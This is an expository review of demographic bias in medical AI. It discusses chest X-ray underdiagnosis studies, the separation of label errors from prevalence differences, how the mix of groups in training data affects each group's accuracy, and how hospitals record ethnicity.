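Annotation shift is harder to deal with. If doctors miss disease more often in one group, some of its ill patients are labeled "no finding", and a network may learn to repeat the mistake. Bernhardt and colleagues point out that a random split puts the same errors in the test labels.

Suppose two groups, A and B, each have 600 ill and 400 healthy patients, and the records wrongly list 120 of group B's ill patients as "no finding". One model is always right, and another reproduces the records exactly.

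| | Against the recorded labels | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Model that is always right | Appears to overdiagnose group B: calls 120 of 520 "healthy" patients ill (23%), against none in group A | No errors in either group |
| Model that copies the records | No errors in either group | Misses 120 of 600 ill patients in group B (20%), against none in group A |

If the test labels contain the same bias as the training labels, an audit can make a biased model look fair and a fair one look biased. An auditor could avoid this by assuming that the test labels are correct. But if the data were split at random, the training labels would then be correct too, and the models could not have learned the bias from them. Bernhardt and colleagues conclude that such audits cannot separate bias in the algorithm from bias in the data, though they say they are not suggesting the models are fair.

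In this example the fair model appears to overdiagnose group B, the opposite of what Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found for underserved patients. But label errors can also produce the underdiagnosis they found. If nothing in the images distinguishes the 120 mislabelled patients from the other ill patients, the network learns that 52% of group B has "no finding" instead of the true 40%. If it can also infer the group from the image, it raises the "no finding" scores of everyone in group B, and wrongly classifies more of the correctly labelled ill patients as having no finding. A higher recorded rate of "no finding" has this effect whether the group is healthier or its doctors miss more disease.

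Zhang and Ghassemi, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, later checked the labels with other colleagues in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022). A radiologist read 1,200 Boston reports that the software had labelled "no finding", about 200 from each combination of sex and ethnic group. The label was correct only 64.1% of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly by sex or ethnic group, so the software's errors are a poor explanation for the gap between Black and White patients. Accuracy did differ by age, and was highest at 18 to 40 and lowest over 80. Part of that difference could arise because a "no finding" label is more likely to be right in a group with more healthy people. The radiologist did not look at the X-rays, so the check could not detect disease that the original reports had missed.

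To avoid relying on the labels, Zhang and colleagues linked the X-rays to hospital records. If doctors had often missed disease in Black patients, Black patients with a given "no finding" score should have fared worse than White patients with the same score. The researchers found no significant difference in hospital deaths between the two groups. Patients whose ethnic group was recorded as "other" died more often than expected from their scores. Death in hospital depends on much besides the lungs, so this is only moderate evidence against mislabelling.

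### The authors' reply

In *Diagnosis*, a news item in the magazine *The Pathologist*, Lee (2022) reports that the authors accepted several of the critics' points in their reply. These concerned prevalence shift, the difficulty of training on biased data and the use of software to produce the "no finding" label. The authors maintained that the data contain biases which developers must address before hospitals use such models.

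The 2021 paper makes the fuller case and anticipates some of the objections. It acknowledges that prevalence differs between groups but holds that underdiagnosis rates should be equal anyway. Even if a model misses a larger share of ill Black patients because Black patients in the data are healthier on average, the patients it misses still go without care.

The study also described how a model could make existing bias worse. Apart from software errors, the underdiagnosis rate counts only patients whose radiologist reported disease. When the rate is higher for Black patients, the model is missing illness that a radiologist found, on top of any illness that doctors had already missed. The label-error argument does not remove this concern, because a model that merely copied the doctors' mistakes would show no gap against the recorded labels. The study's further claim, that the models amplify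 doctors' bias, requires evidence about the cause of the gap, and the study had none that could rule out differences in age or illness.

### Repeating the comparison with balanced test sets

Glocker and colleagues, who include the three critics, tested the explanation directly in a study of encoded characteristics published in 2023, after the 2021 preprint. They trained similar networks on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR and chose a threshold that gave an overall false positive rate of 20%. They then resampled the test patients to balance ethnic group, age and prevalence.

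| | White, original | Black, original | White, balanced | Black, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill patients called healthy, MIMIC-CXR | 19% | 25% | 20% | 21% |
| Ill patients called healthy, CheXpert | 20% | 23% | 20% | 20% |
| Pleural effusions missed, MIMIC-CXR | 16% | 21% | 15% | 20% |
| Pleural effusions missed, CheXpert | 23% | 29% | 22% | 28% |

Balancing nearly eliminated the gap for "no finding". Prevalence in the test set does not affect the underdiagnosis rate at a fixed threshold, so the gap must have narrowed mainly because the ill patients in each group became more alike in age and probably in type of disease.

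The gap for pleural effusion hardly changed. In CheXpert, the balanced AUROC was lower for Black patients (0.85, against 0.87 for White patients), so the model was worse at ranking Black patients with effusion above those without it. In MIMIC-CXR, the balanced AUROC was slightly higher for Black patients (0.90 against 0.89), and the model raised fewer false alarms for them. It missed more effusions in Black patients there because it gave them lower scores in general, which a different threshold could offset.

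Glocker and colleagues also tested each network on the other hospital's patients. The gaps were much the same whichever hospital had supplied the training data, and the researchers took this as a sign that the composition of the test sets was responsible. But the same software labelled both datasets, and doctors in Boston and California may share biases, so the gaps could also be similar because both networks learned the same errors.

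Balancing also cannot correct wrong labels. In Boston, 38% of Black patients' images carry the label "no finding", compared with 29% of White patients'. If part of this gap exists because radiologists overlook disease in Black patients, matching on that label counts patients whose disease was missed as having none.

Balancing between ethnic groups also does not address the age gap, which was the largest gap in the 2021 study for some comparisons. In the worked example, even if prevalence in the test set were equal in both age groups, the model would still classify 5% of ill older women and 25% of ill younger women as healthy.

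### A foundation model that did worse after balancing

In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2022) used the same method on a foundation model, a large network pretrained on many images so that developers can adapt it to specific tasks with little additional data. The model was proprietary and had been pretrained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays from India and the United States. They built three disease classifiers on top of it and compared them with an ordinary network trained on CheXpert.

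On the balanced test set, the foundation-model classifiers performed worse overall and varied more across subgroups. Youden's J (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate) for "no finding" was 6.8% to 7.8% lower for women than each classifier's average across all subgroups, and for pleural effusion it was 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients. These drops are relative, so an 11% drop from an average J of 0.50 would give a J of about 0.445.

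J counts both false negatives and false positives, so a lower value means that a classifier is less accurate for a group, but not necessarily that it misses more disease. The result for Black patients is still harder to dismiss than the 2021 gaps, because it remained after the researchers matched ethnic groups on age and prevalence. The result for women is less secure, because the researchers did not match men with women, and the two groups could still have differed in age and illness in the test set.

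### Vision-language models and radiologists

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested CheXzero, a model trained without disease labels to match Boston X-rays with the text of their reports. It diagnoses a disease by comparing an image with two sentences, such as "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia", and picking the better match. In principle, training without disease labels leaves less room for labelling errors, though any bias in how radiologists write reports remains.

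The model more often underdiagnosed women, Black patients and patients aged 18 to 40 on "no finding" in the Boston data. The underdiagnosis rates of women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80 differed by about 20 percentage points. Overdiagnosis again showed the opposite pattern. The researchers found significant differences in prevalence between the subgroups but did not correct the error rates for them, and they describe no adjustment for age. The Boston results therefore repeat the 2021 finding on a new kind of model but do not establish its cause.

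They also compared the model with three radiologists on 666 CheXpert images labeled by other radiologists. The model detected disease about as well as the three radiologists, but its gaps between subgroups were larger. Because the model and the radiologists read images from the same patients, a difference in patient mix cannot by itself explain why the model's gaps were larger. Patient mix could still explain this indirectly if the model used signs of age or race to adjust its scores and the radiologists did not.

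The sample was very small for this purpose. Black patients supplied about 5% of CheXpert's images, which would be about 36 of the 666, and only those with the disease in question count towards a missed-diagnosis rate. The reported p-value for the racial gap in one condition, an enlarged central chest area, is 8.8 × 10⁻⁹³. A few dozen patients could not provide such strong evidence, so the figure probably reflects the 1,000 random resamples the researchers drew from the same images. Some of their results on Spanish X-rays have the same weakness. The largest age gap, 100 points for detecting a breathing tube in the neck, comes from only 163 images in total.

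Yang and colleagues also found that the model's internal features predicted patients' age, sex and race better than radiologists could, and suggested that this might drive the bias. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that models for eye and skin images also contain demographic information. But its presence does not show that a model uses it. In the earlier study, Glocker and colleagues predicted race from X-rays with an AUROC of about 0.78 using features from a network trained only on everyday photographs, which could not have learned anything about race and disease. In their own disease model, they found no obvious alignment between race and the "no finding" score, but younger patients clustered towards "no finding", as the prevalence explanation predicts.

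### How much of the claim survives

| Study | Matched for age? | Matched for prevalence? | Result for Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues | No | No | More underdiagnosis on "no finding" |
| Zhang and colleagues | No | No | Same gap at a fixed threshold, but no significant difference in AUROC or calibration error |
| Glocker and colleagues, encoded characteristics | Between ethnic groups | Between ethnic groups | "No finding" gap almost gone, more missed effusions |
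| Glocker and colleagues, foundation model | Between ethnic groups | Between ethnic groups | Less accurate on effusions |
| Yang and colleagues | No | Measured but not corrected | More underdiagnosis on "no finding" |

The measurement has held up. At a single threshold, these models call ill Black patients healthy more often than ill White patients in the Boston data, and a hospital with the same patients would see the same gap. The evidence does not support the stronger claim that the networks have learned to treat Black patients' X-rays differently across the board. Differences in age and recorded illness account for most of the "no finding" gap. There is better evidence that the models perform worse for Black patients on pleural effusion, particularly at Stanford. The original finding for younger patients is real, but none of these studies has separated it from prevalence. The gap for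 women is small in the ordinary networks, which called 21% of ill women and 19% of ill men healthy in MIMIC-CXR, both before and after balancing.

It is still unclear whether doctors' own underdiagnosis contributed, because every "no finding" label in these collections comes from a radiologist's reading or report. Finding out would require an independent test of who was ill, such as CT scans of patients whose X-rays appeared clear, with enough patients from each group.

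The remedy for underdiagnosis depends on its cause. Bernhardt and colleagues say that resampling, reweighting or adjusted thresholds can correct for population and prevalence shift, but not for annotation shift. In MIMIC-CXR, the AUROC for "no finding" is 0.85 for both Black and White patients, so a somewhat higher threshold for Black patients would bring their underdiagnosis and overdiagnosis rates close to those of White patients. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues considered separate thresholds and objected that staff would need to know each patient's group, that race has no clear boundaries, and that small groups provide too few patients to set a threshold reliably. The main alternative is to train the network to equalise its error rates. Zhang and colleagues tried three methods of doing this, and the gaps closed only when the penalties were strong enough to make the model worse for every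 group.

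## How the patient mix in training data affects each group

When a model misses more illness in a small group of patients, a common response is to add more of those patients to the development cohort. Whether this works depends on why the model does worse for them. The group may have too few examples, which makes the model's estimates for it imprecise. More patients from the same source will fix this. Or the same measurements may indicate different risks in different groups. A model that cannot tell the groups apart then predicts an average of their risks, weighted by the training mix, and more data with the same mix does not change that average.

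### A shortage of examples

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, describe a model's error in group g as

error in g ≈ σ² / n_g^p + τ² / n^q + δ,

where n_g is the number of training patients from the group and n is the number from all groups together. The σ² term shrinks as the group's own numbers grow. The τ² term shrinks with patients from any group, since much of what a model learns about failing kidneys applies to everyone. The floor, δ, remains however much data the developers collect, because patients with identical records can have different outcomes.

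A training set should therefore not always copy the population's proportions. Suppose that 90% of patients belong to group A and 10% to group B, that both groups have the same constants with p = 1, and that the developers can include 10,000 patients. A 75/25 mix then gives the lowest overall error, because an extra patient reduces error more in the group with fewer training patients. Compared with a 90/10 mix, the σ² term falls by 60% in group B and rises by 20% in group A, and its average over the population falls by 20%.

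Developers who cannot collect more patients can reweight the records they have. In Rolf and colleagues' experiments, this helped, but less than a better mix of patients would have. When a few records carry large weights, the results depend on the quirks of those records.

### One score for patients with different risks

The averaging problem follows from a basic rule of probability. Among patients with readings x, the share who die is the sum, over groups, of each group's death rate at those readings times its share of the patients who have them:

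Among patients with features x, the expected outcome is the average of each group's expected outcome, weighted by that group's share of those patients: E[Y | X = x] = sum over a of E[Y | X = x, A = a] × P(A = a | X = x), where Y is the outcome and A is the patient's group.

Here E[Y | X = x] is the probability of death, and it is also the score that a model without the subgroup as an input approaches as its training data grow. The weights come from the training cohort:

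P(A = a | X = x) = P(X = x | A = a) × P(A = a) / P(X = x).

If the readings are equally common in both groups, the weights equal the groups' shares of the cohort. Suppose patients with certain readings have a 10% risk of death in group A and 20% in group B.

| Training mix (A/B) | Score for everyone | Error for A | Error for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | 11% | 1 point too high | 9 points too low |
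| 75/25 | 12.5% | 2.5 points too high | 7.5 points too low |
| 50/50 | 15% | 5 points too high | 5 points too low |

No mix gives both groups the right score. If staff act on risks above 12%, the model trained on the 90/10 mix flags none of these patients, though those in group B face a 20% risk. The model trained on the 50/50 mix flags them all, including the patients in group A, whose risk is 10%. In a 90/10 population, balancing also makes the model less accurate overall, raising the average squared distance between score and true risk from 0.0009 to 0.0025, although within group B it falls from 0.0081 to 0.0025. When examples are scarce, favouring the minority somewhat can improve overall accuracy, but here any move away from the population's own mix reduces it.

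The averaging problem disappears when the inputs account for the whole difference in risk between groups, which Pfohl and colleagues call covariate shift. A sufficiently flexible model then approaches the same scores whatever the mix of patients in its training data. A model too simple to fit every kind of patient will still fit the most common kinds best.

The direct remedy is therefore to add an input that accounts for the difference. If group B's extra risk comes from untreated diabetes, a blood sugar test may be enough. If nobody knows the reason, developers can add the subgroup itself as an input or fit a separate model for each group, but the second option brings back the shortage of examples. In the 90/10 cohort, an estimate from group B's patients alone is typically closer to the true risk than the pooled 11% once about 20 of them have these readings. If group B's risk were 12% instead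 of 20%, it would take more than 300 patients. Pooling makes sense for small groups whose risks are close to everyone else's.

### When the inputs reveal the group

Most real models have partial information about a patient's group, because clinical data carry traces of age, sex and ethnicity. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) found in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can learn patients' race or ethnicity from vital signs alone. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026) reports that models predicted sex from tissue slides with an average AUROC of 0.83 across organs, age group with 0.73 and self-reported race with 0.66. Training on demographically balanced slides lowered each figure by less than 0.02.

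When the records partly reveal a patient's group, the weights differ from patient to patient. Suppose the records in the earlier example also contain a marker, such as a particular scanner setting, that appears in 90% of group B's patients and 10% of group A's and is unrelated to risk within either group. In a 90/10 cohort, half of the patients with the marker belong to group B, so all patients with the marker score 15%, while those without it score 10.1%. Group B's average score rises from 11% to 14.5%, and group A's falls from 11% to 10.6%. With a 50/50 mix, the averages are 18.2% for group B and 11.8% for group A. The marker makes the model more accurate for both groups, so the presence of such clues about ethnicity or sex is not in itself evidence of harm.

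### Experiments that vary the training mix

The best-known early experiment varied the share of women in the training data. Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020), in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, trained networks to recognise 14 chest diseases in the NIH X-rays, with women supplying 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training images. They kept the total number of images the same and gave the male and female sets equal numbers of cases of each disease. They repeated the experiment with 20 random splits and measured the AUROC separately for men and women.

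Networks did worse on the sex missing from their training data. Even when the minority sex made up 25% of the training data, its average AUROC was significantly lower than with a balanced set. At 50%, its AUROC was not significantly different from that of a network trained on that sex alone. Halving the number of women's images therefore made little difference to performance on women, as expected once a group has enough examples. The pattern held in CheXpert and with two other network designs. Differences in prevalence cannot explain the drop, because the design equalised the number of cases. Larrazabal and colleagues attribute it to anatomical differences between men's and women's images.

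Later results have been more mixed. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, cite two studies by other teams in which performance on women's scans stayed flat, and sometimes fell, as the share of women in training rose. In their own experiments, they retrained the last layer of a trained network on 11 datasets of equal size in which a subgroup's share rose from 0% to 100%. For pleural effusion in MIMIC-CXR, the share of older patients did not affect accuracy in either age group. For skin lesions, accuracy on images from one source fell by almost 10% when the retraining data contained no images from that source.

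The distance between subgroups in the network's internal features, among patients with the same diagnosis, helped predict which groups would benefit from a change in the training mix. Three common explanations did not: rarity in the original data, poor initial results, and an unusual share of cases. Alloula and colleagues measure the distance as total variation, which is 0 if two groups' features have the same distribution and 1 if they do not overlap. They prove that if the distance is at most ε, changing the mix can change a subgroup's accuracy by at most 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy. With ε = 0.01 and no overall change, the limit is 2 percentage points. In practice, characteristics of the image, such as the direction of the X-ray, separated patients more than demographic characteristics did. When the researchers adapted two large radiology models, balancing by sex or race had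 little effect, while balancing by view or procedure raised subgroup accuracy by two to three points.

These findings conflict with those of Larrazabal and colleagues less than they appear to. The starting network had already trained on a random sample containing both groups, so even when a group made up 0% of the retraining data, the network had trained on some of its patients. When Alloula and colleagues trained whole networks from scratch, the effect of the mix was up to ten times as large. They also caution that finding no effect for White and non-White patients does not show whether the mix affects finer ethnic groups.

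Two smaller studies looked at race directly. In *Racial disparities in continuous glucose monitoring-based 60-min glucose predictions*, Thomsen, Li and colleagues (2025) forecast the blood sugar of people with type 1 diabetes an hour ahead. For each of 205 participants, they trained 11 models on 100 other people, varying the proportion of White people from none to all. Moving from an all-Black to an all-White training set changed the typical error from 2.05 to 2.06 mmol/L for Black participants and from 2.04 to 2.01 for White participants. The 0.04 difference between those changes was statistically significant (p = 0.02) but much smaller than the gap of about 0.5 between children and adults. After each model trained further on the participant's own earlier readings, the difference shrank to 0.02 and was no longer significant.

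*An investigation of race bias in deep learning-based segmentation of prostate MRI* compares networks trained on different mixes of Black and White patients, using each to outline the prostate on scans of 32 matched pairs. The networks produced the best outlines for both races when half of the training patients were Black and half were White. The racial difference was significant only when the training data included no Black patients (p = 0.03). With so few pairs, the study could have missed moderate gaps at the other mixes.

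Most of these experiments measured accuracy or AUROC, and neither detects the averaging problem well. A model that scores everyone 11% and one that scores everyone 15% make the same decisions at a threshold of 50%, so their accuracy is the same. A group's AUROC also stays the same if the change in mix moves all of the group's scores up or down without changing their order. The mix can therefore have no effect on accuracy in an experiment while the predicted risks for one group move far from the truth. Checking calibration within each group would reveal this.

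### Adding patients from other hospitals

Developers who want more patients from a small group often have to take them from another hospital. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, tested the effect of adding such patients, using 12 eICU hospitals with more than 2,000 intensive care records each. For each hospital, they trained models on 1,000 of its own patients, then on those patients plus 1,000 from another hospital, and tested both on 400 of the first hospital's patients. They did the same in MIMIC-IV, treating elective, emergency and urgent admissions as separate data sources.

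Adding the same patients to the training data could improve accuracy for one group and worsen it for another. At one hospital, adding patients from any source improved accuracy for White and Black patients but usually worsened it for patients recorded as "Other". A group's accuracy had no statistically significant link to the increase in its share of the training data, the number of patients added from that group, or how closely those patients resembled the hospital's own.

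This is weak evidence that the mix is irrelevant, because the groups in the test sets were small. At the hospital just mentioned, "Other" patients made up 5% of records, or about 21 in a test set of 400, so a single changed prediction moves their accuracy by almost 5 points. In MIMIC-IV, adding emergency patients to the urgent ones lowered accuracy for Black patients by 4.2 points, but the urgent group contained only 17 Black patients, so the drop is equivalent to less than one changed prediction. Each addition also changed the hospital and the amount of data as well as the ethnic mix. Developers still cannot assume that increasing a group's share of the training data will raise its accuracy, and they need to check each group after every addition.

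Tan and colleagues found a much stronger predictor of accuracy in what they call mean discrepancy, the difference between the share of patients a model flags and the share who have the outcome. Part of the link is true by construction. A false alarm adds one to the number flagged, and a missed case takes one away, so

mean discrepancy = |false alarms − missed cases| / patients,

error rate = (false alarms + missed cases) / patients.

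The discrepancy can never exceed the error rate, which is one minus accuracy. The two are close when most errors are of one kind, as they are with rare outcomes and a high threshold. Per 10,000 stays, the mortality model that Röösli and colleagues rebuilt missed 861 deaths and raised 186 false alarms, which gives a discrepancy of 6.8% and an error rate of 10.5%. A strong correlation between the two is therefore unsurprising. Advising developers to choose the source that most reduces the discrepancy is also close to advising them to choose the one that works best on the test patients, so they would need a separate set of patients to confirm the gain.

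The researchers then combined added data with calibration. They used isotonic regression, which replaces each score with the observed outcome rate among patients with similar scores, while ensuring that a higher score never gets a lower risk. They fitted it on 200 held-out patients from the training mixture. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the best, median and worst choice of added source.

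| Choice of source | Black | Black, calibrated | Other | Other, calibrated | White | White, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | +4.2 | +3.4 | +6.1 | +8.7 | +2.3 | +2.8 |
| Median | +0.6 | +1.5 | +1.2 | +0.1 | +0.7 | +2.2 |
| Worst | −4.1 | −5.9 | −3.4 | −13.0 | −3.4 | +1.2 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that the combination is generally the most effective. In the best case this holds for White and "Other" patients but not for Black patients, and in the worst case calibration worsened results for both minority groups. Only White patients gained consistently. This is consistent with how the calibration worked, because at most of these hospitals a majority of the 200 patients would have been White. A single curve fitted to a mix of patients also cannot correct a score that averages over groups with different risks. If 11% of all the patients who score 11% die, the curve does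 not change the score, even though 20% of those in group B die.

The paper also argues that choosing better data matters more than calibrating afterwards. But to support this, it compares the best source without calibration to the worst source with calibration, which favours data choice.

### Equal numbers from thirty groups

Al Noman and colleagues balanced patients within one hospital. They divided their MIMIC-IV training patients into 30 combinations of ethnic group, sex and insurance, and randomly reduced each combination to the size of the smallest. They then took a mortality model already trained on all 17,883 stays, froze most of it, replaced its final layers and trained only those on the balanced sample. They did not balance by deaths, so death rates could still differ between combinations.

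At a threshold of 0.5, false alarms fell in every insurance group while the model still caught about 80% of deaths or more:

| Insurance | False positive rate before | False positive rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Medicaid | 23% | 18% |
| Medicare | 31% | 23% |
| Other | 23% | 18% |

The gap between Medicare patients and the others narrowed from 8 points to 5, but errors still differed between groups with equal numbers in training. Across the four largest subgroups of White patients, the share of deaths the adjusted model predicted ranged from 68% to 78%.

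The study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the balancing. The smallest combination had only 9 of the 4,400 test patients, so if the training data had similar proportions, the balanced sample contained around 1,100 stays. The adjusted model also had new, larger final layers, and the study has no comparison with a model whose final layers were retrained on an unbalanced random sample of the same size. False alarms fell for everyone, which would also happen if retraining had simply lowered most scores.

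The reweighting method tested alongside it scored well on accuracy, AUROC and false alarms. A developer choosing by any of these measures would have picked the method that missed the most deaths.

### Does representative or balanced data make a model fair?

Developers often hear that training data should be representative and also that they should be balanced, but these recommendations differ when 90% of the population is in group A. Representative data give the right average risk for the whole population, which is useful when the model will serve exactly those patients, but they do not make the score right for each group. Balanced data move the average towards the minority's risk. If a group has too few examples, a mix between the two can work better than either.

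Balancing groups by removing patients shrinks the dataset. Cutting a 90/10 cohort of 10,000 to equal groups leaves 2,000 patients. *Building a Machine Learning Model to Predict Postpartum Depression* reports a slightly lower AUROC for Hispanic patients than for White patients (0.713 against 0.726), and removing White patients from the data did not fully close the gap. The gap at that hospital could have been due to chance (p = 0.17), but a similar one was significant in a larger dataset.

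Some developers go further and reweight patients so that every group has the same outcome prevalence. Each patient gets a weight of P(outcome) × P(group) / P(outcome, group). In a 90/10 cohort where 10% of group A and 20% of group B die, deaths in group B get a weight of 0.55 and survivors in group B a weight of 1.11. After weighting, 11% of each group dies. If the original difference was an accident of how the hospital collected its data, this removes a misleading association between group and outcome. But if group B really is sicker, the model will tend to underestimate that group's risk.

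Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, show that whether joint balancing helps depends on the cause of the link. They trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was small or large, with a patch of coloured noise that matched the answer in at least 90% of training images. On test images where the colour was uninformative, accuracy was 72% overall and 38% in the worst group. Joint balancing raised these to 88% and 84%. In another version, the colour depended on both the digit and the group, much as a clinical sign might depend on both disease and age, and the balanced network misclassified every image in the worst group. Balancing also failed when the data contained another misleading clue that the researchers had not balanced.

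Representative data are still worth collecting because they include enough patients from a small group for the model to learn from and for researchers to measure its performance on that group. They cannot guarantee fairness, because a cohort can match the population perfectly and still lack the measurement that explains why two groups' risks differ.

### Synthetic patients

When data from real patients are scarce, developers can add generated data. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2023) trained a diffusion model, a type of image generator, on 201,055 CheXpert X-rays. They then trained a disease classifier on both real and generated images. On the NIH X-rays, which the classifier had not seen, the average AUROC for five conditions rose by 5.2% and the gap between men and women shrank by 44.6%.

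The synthetic images probably helped by varying the training data, which made the classifier less dependent on quirks of Stanford's images. Balancing the sexes does not explain this result, because the X-ray generator was given only the diagnosis, not the patient's sex. The skin experiments are closer to a test of balancing. In these, Ktena and colleagues cut the under-represented sex to at most 100 images and had the generator produce images for a chosen sex and condition. On Australian images, sensitivity for four high-risk conditions rose by 63.5%, and the gap between the sexes was 7.5 times smaller. But the generator had also trained on unlabelled images from the Australian source, so part of the gain may have come from real data that the comparison model lacked.

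Three dermatologists judged half of the synthetic skin images good enough to diagnose. Their first diagnosis of those images matched the intended condition 56% of the time, about the same as for real images. Synthetic data can extend what the generator has learned, including from unlabelled or majority patients. But they cannot show how a disease looks in a group with no cases in the generator's training data, and if doctors mislabelled a group's patients, the generator will reproduce the mistake.

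### Hiding the group from the model

Another approach, fair representation learning, keeps the training mix unchanged and tries to stop the model from using a patient's subgroup. Developers train a network so that its internal features carry no information about the subgroup, often by training it against a second network that predicts the subgroup from those features. In the marker example, the model could no longer use the marker, so Group B's average score would fall from 14.5% back to 11%, and both groups' scores would become less accurate.

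Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, prove that this problem is general. They call the method effective if it removes subgroup information that ordinary training would have kept, and harmless if the remaining features predict the outcome as well as the full inputs do. The proof has three steps:

1. Ordinary training keeps subgroup information only if it helps to predict the outcome in the training data. The method can therefore be effective only if the information is useful there.
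2. Removing the information costs nothing only if it does not help to predict the outcome in the test data.
3. If the training and test patients come from the same distribution, the information cannot be both useful and useless, so the method cannot be both effective and harmless.

The proof assumes unlimited data and a network that keeps exactly the useful information. Jones and colleagues checked the result in 660 training runs on chest X-rays, skin images and eye scans. When training and test images came from the same distribution, the method matched ordinary training or did worse in both subgroups. This helps explain why Zhang and colleagues could close gaps in chest X-ray models only by making the models worse for every group.

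There is more reason to use the method when the training data contain a bias that will be absent where the model is used. To test this, Jones and colleagues left the test images unchanged and biased one subgroup's training data by dropping patients, altering images or changing labels. The method helped the disadvantaged group only when they had altered the images and the network could easily tell the subgroups apart. When the subgroups were hard to tell apart, it substantially reduced accuracy for both, probably because the features that identify the group were entangled with those that identify the disease.

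These experiments treated the original datasets as unbiased, which is doubtful for chest X-rays whose labels come from software and radiologists' reports. To know whether hiding the group will help, a hospital would also need to know which links between group and outcome in its own records come from errors and which reflect how ill its patients are.

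## How groups are recorded and how few patients some contain

To compare a model's errors between Black and White patients, an analyst needs to know each patient's race and needs enough deaths in each group to estimate an error rate. Hospital data often fall short on both. In the Boston records, the ethnic category with the highest death rate consists mostly of patients with no recorded ethnicity. In Al Noman and colleagues' audit, at least half of the subgroups contain five deaths or fewer.

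### Who records ethnicity and sex

According to MIMIC's *The admissions table*, ethnicity, insurance, religion and marital status come from the hospital's administrative system for admissions, discharges and transfers. Staff record ethnicity again at each admission, so the same person can have different entries for different stays. In the Boston emergency department, patients choose from a list with both broad entries, such as "Asian", and narrower ones, such as "Asian - Chinese".

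Researchers then merge these entries into a few groups, and their rules differ. Röösli and colleagues used five groups, counting Black Hispanic patients as Black, White Hispanic patients as Hispanic, and American Indian and Pacific Islander patients as "other". Brown University's *dataset demographics*, a summary of MIMIC-IV's patients, groups Portuguese patients with Hispanic patients, while Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023), in *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, count Portuguese patients as White.

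Röösli and colleagues found that sex was recorded as either female or male for every stay in their Boston and Stanford cohorts. Comparisons between men and women in these cohorts therefore lose no patients to missing labels, but they cannot show how well a model works for nonbinary patients.

### What "other" contains

In the MIMIC-III mortality cohort that Röösli and colleagues used, "other" makes up 13.8% of stays and has the highest death rate of the five groups, at 18.7%, compared with 13.8% for Asian patients, 12.9% for White patients, 9.2% for Black patients and 8.1% for Hispanic patients. A reader might conclude that some small ethnic minorities fare very badly in Boston's intensive care units.

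*A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) gives a breakdown for the same cohort that suggests otherwise:

| Entry in the records | Stays | Died in hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 2,186 | 20.3% |
| Other, or no matching category | 573 | 14.0% |
| Declined to answer | 199 | 12.6% |

These add up to 49 more stays than Röösli and colleagues' "other" group, because the two teams sorted a few entries differently. Three-quarters of the group are people of unknown ethnicity. The death rate among the rest is 13.6%, close to the cohort average.

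Severe illness is one reason ethnicity goes unrecorded, which probably explains why patients of unknown ethnicity die more often. Siddiqui, Bouhassira and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Role of Race in End-of-Life Care*, studied 9,083 intensive care admissions at the same hospital in 2019 and 2020. "Unknown" covered patients who declined to answer and those too ill to do so. This group made up 13% of admissions but 22.7% of deaths, and about 24% of its patients died, compared with 12% of everyone else. The researchers suggest that some were too sick for normal registration and that others may have had little earlier contact with the health system. They searched 258 charts for the missing information and could identify race in only 14%.

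A fairness gap for "other" in these data is therefore largely a comparison between very ill patients and the rest. The ethnicity label could even depend on the outcome. If staff fill in missing entries once patients are well enough to answer, survivors are more likely to have a recorded ethnicity. A model with ethnicity as an input would then learn from information that did not exist at prediction time, like the length-of-stay input that Uddin and colleagues had to remove.

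### The same label in two hospitals

In the 2021 comparison paper, the "other" group at Stanford has 24,633 hospital patients. Only 22% are of unknown ethnicity, 60% have a recorded race that fits none of the standard categories, and 10% are Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander. Patients of unknown ethnicity again died most often, at 5.7%, compared with 2.3% of those whose recorded race fits no standard category. In the same paper's analysis of MIMIC-III, "other" also includes Asian and Hispanic patients, which raises its share of the cohort to 19.5% and lowers its death rate to 16.3%.

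The meaning of a label changes even more between countries. *Fairness-Aware Interpretable Modeling (FAIM) for Trustworthy Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2024) uses emergency records from Boston and Singapore. In the Boston data, "others" means anyone who is not Asian, Black, Hispanic or White. In the Singapore data, it means anyone who is not Chinese, Indian or Malay, so it includes White patients.

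Differences in recording can look like a demographic shift. Suppose that two hospitals have identical patients, 70% White, 20% Black and 10% from other groups. The first hospital records everyone's ethnicity. The second misses it for 10% of each group, and analysts count those patients as "other". If 30% of the unrecorded patients die and 10% of the rest do, the two cohorts look like this:

| | Share, hospital 1 | Died, hospital 1 | Share, hospital 2 | Died, hospital 2 |
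|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 70% | 12% | 63% | 10% |
| Black | 20% | 12% | 18% | 10% |
| "Other" | 10% | 12% | 19% | 21% |

The second hospital appears to have nearly twice as many patients from small minorities, and these patients appear to die at twice the rate of everyone else. Its White and Black groups are also missing their sickest patients, so a model's error rates within those groups could also differ between the hospitals.

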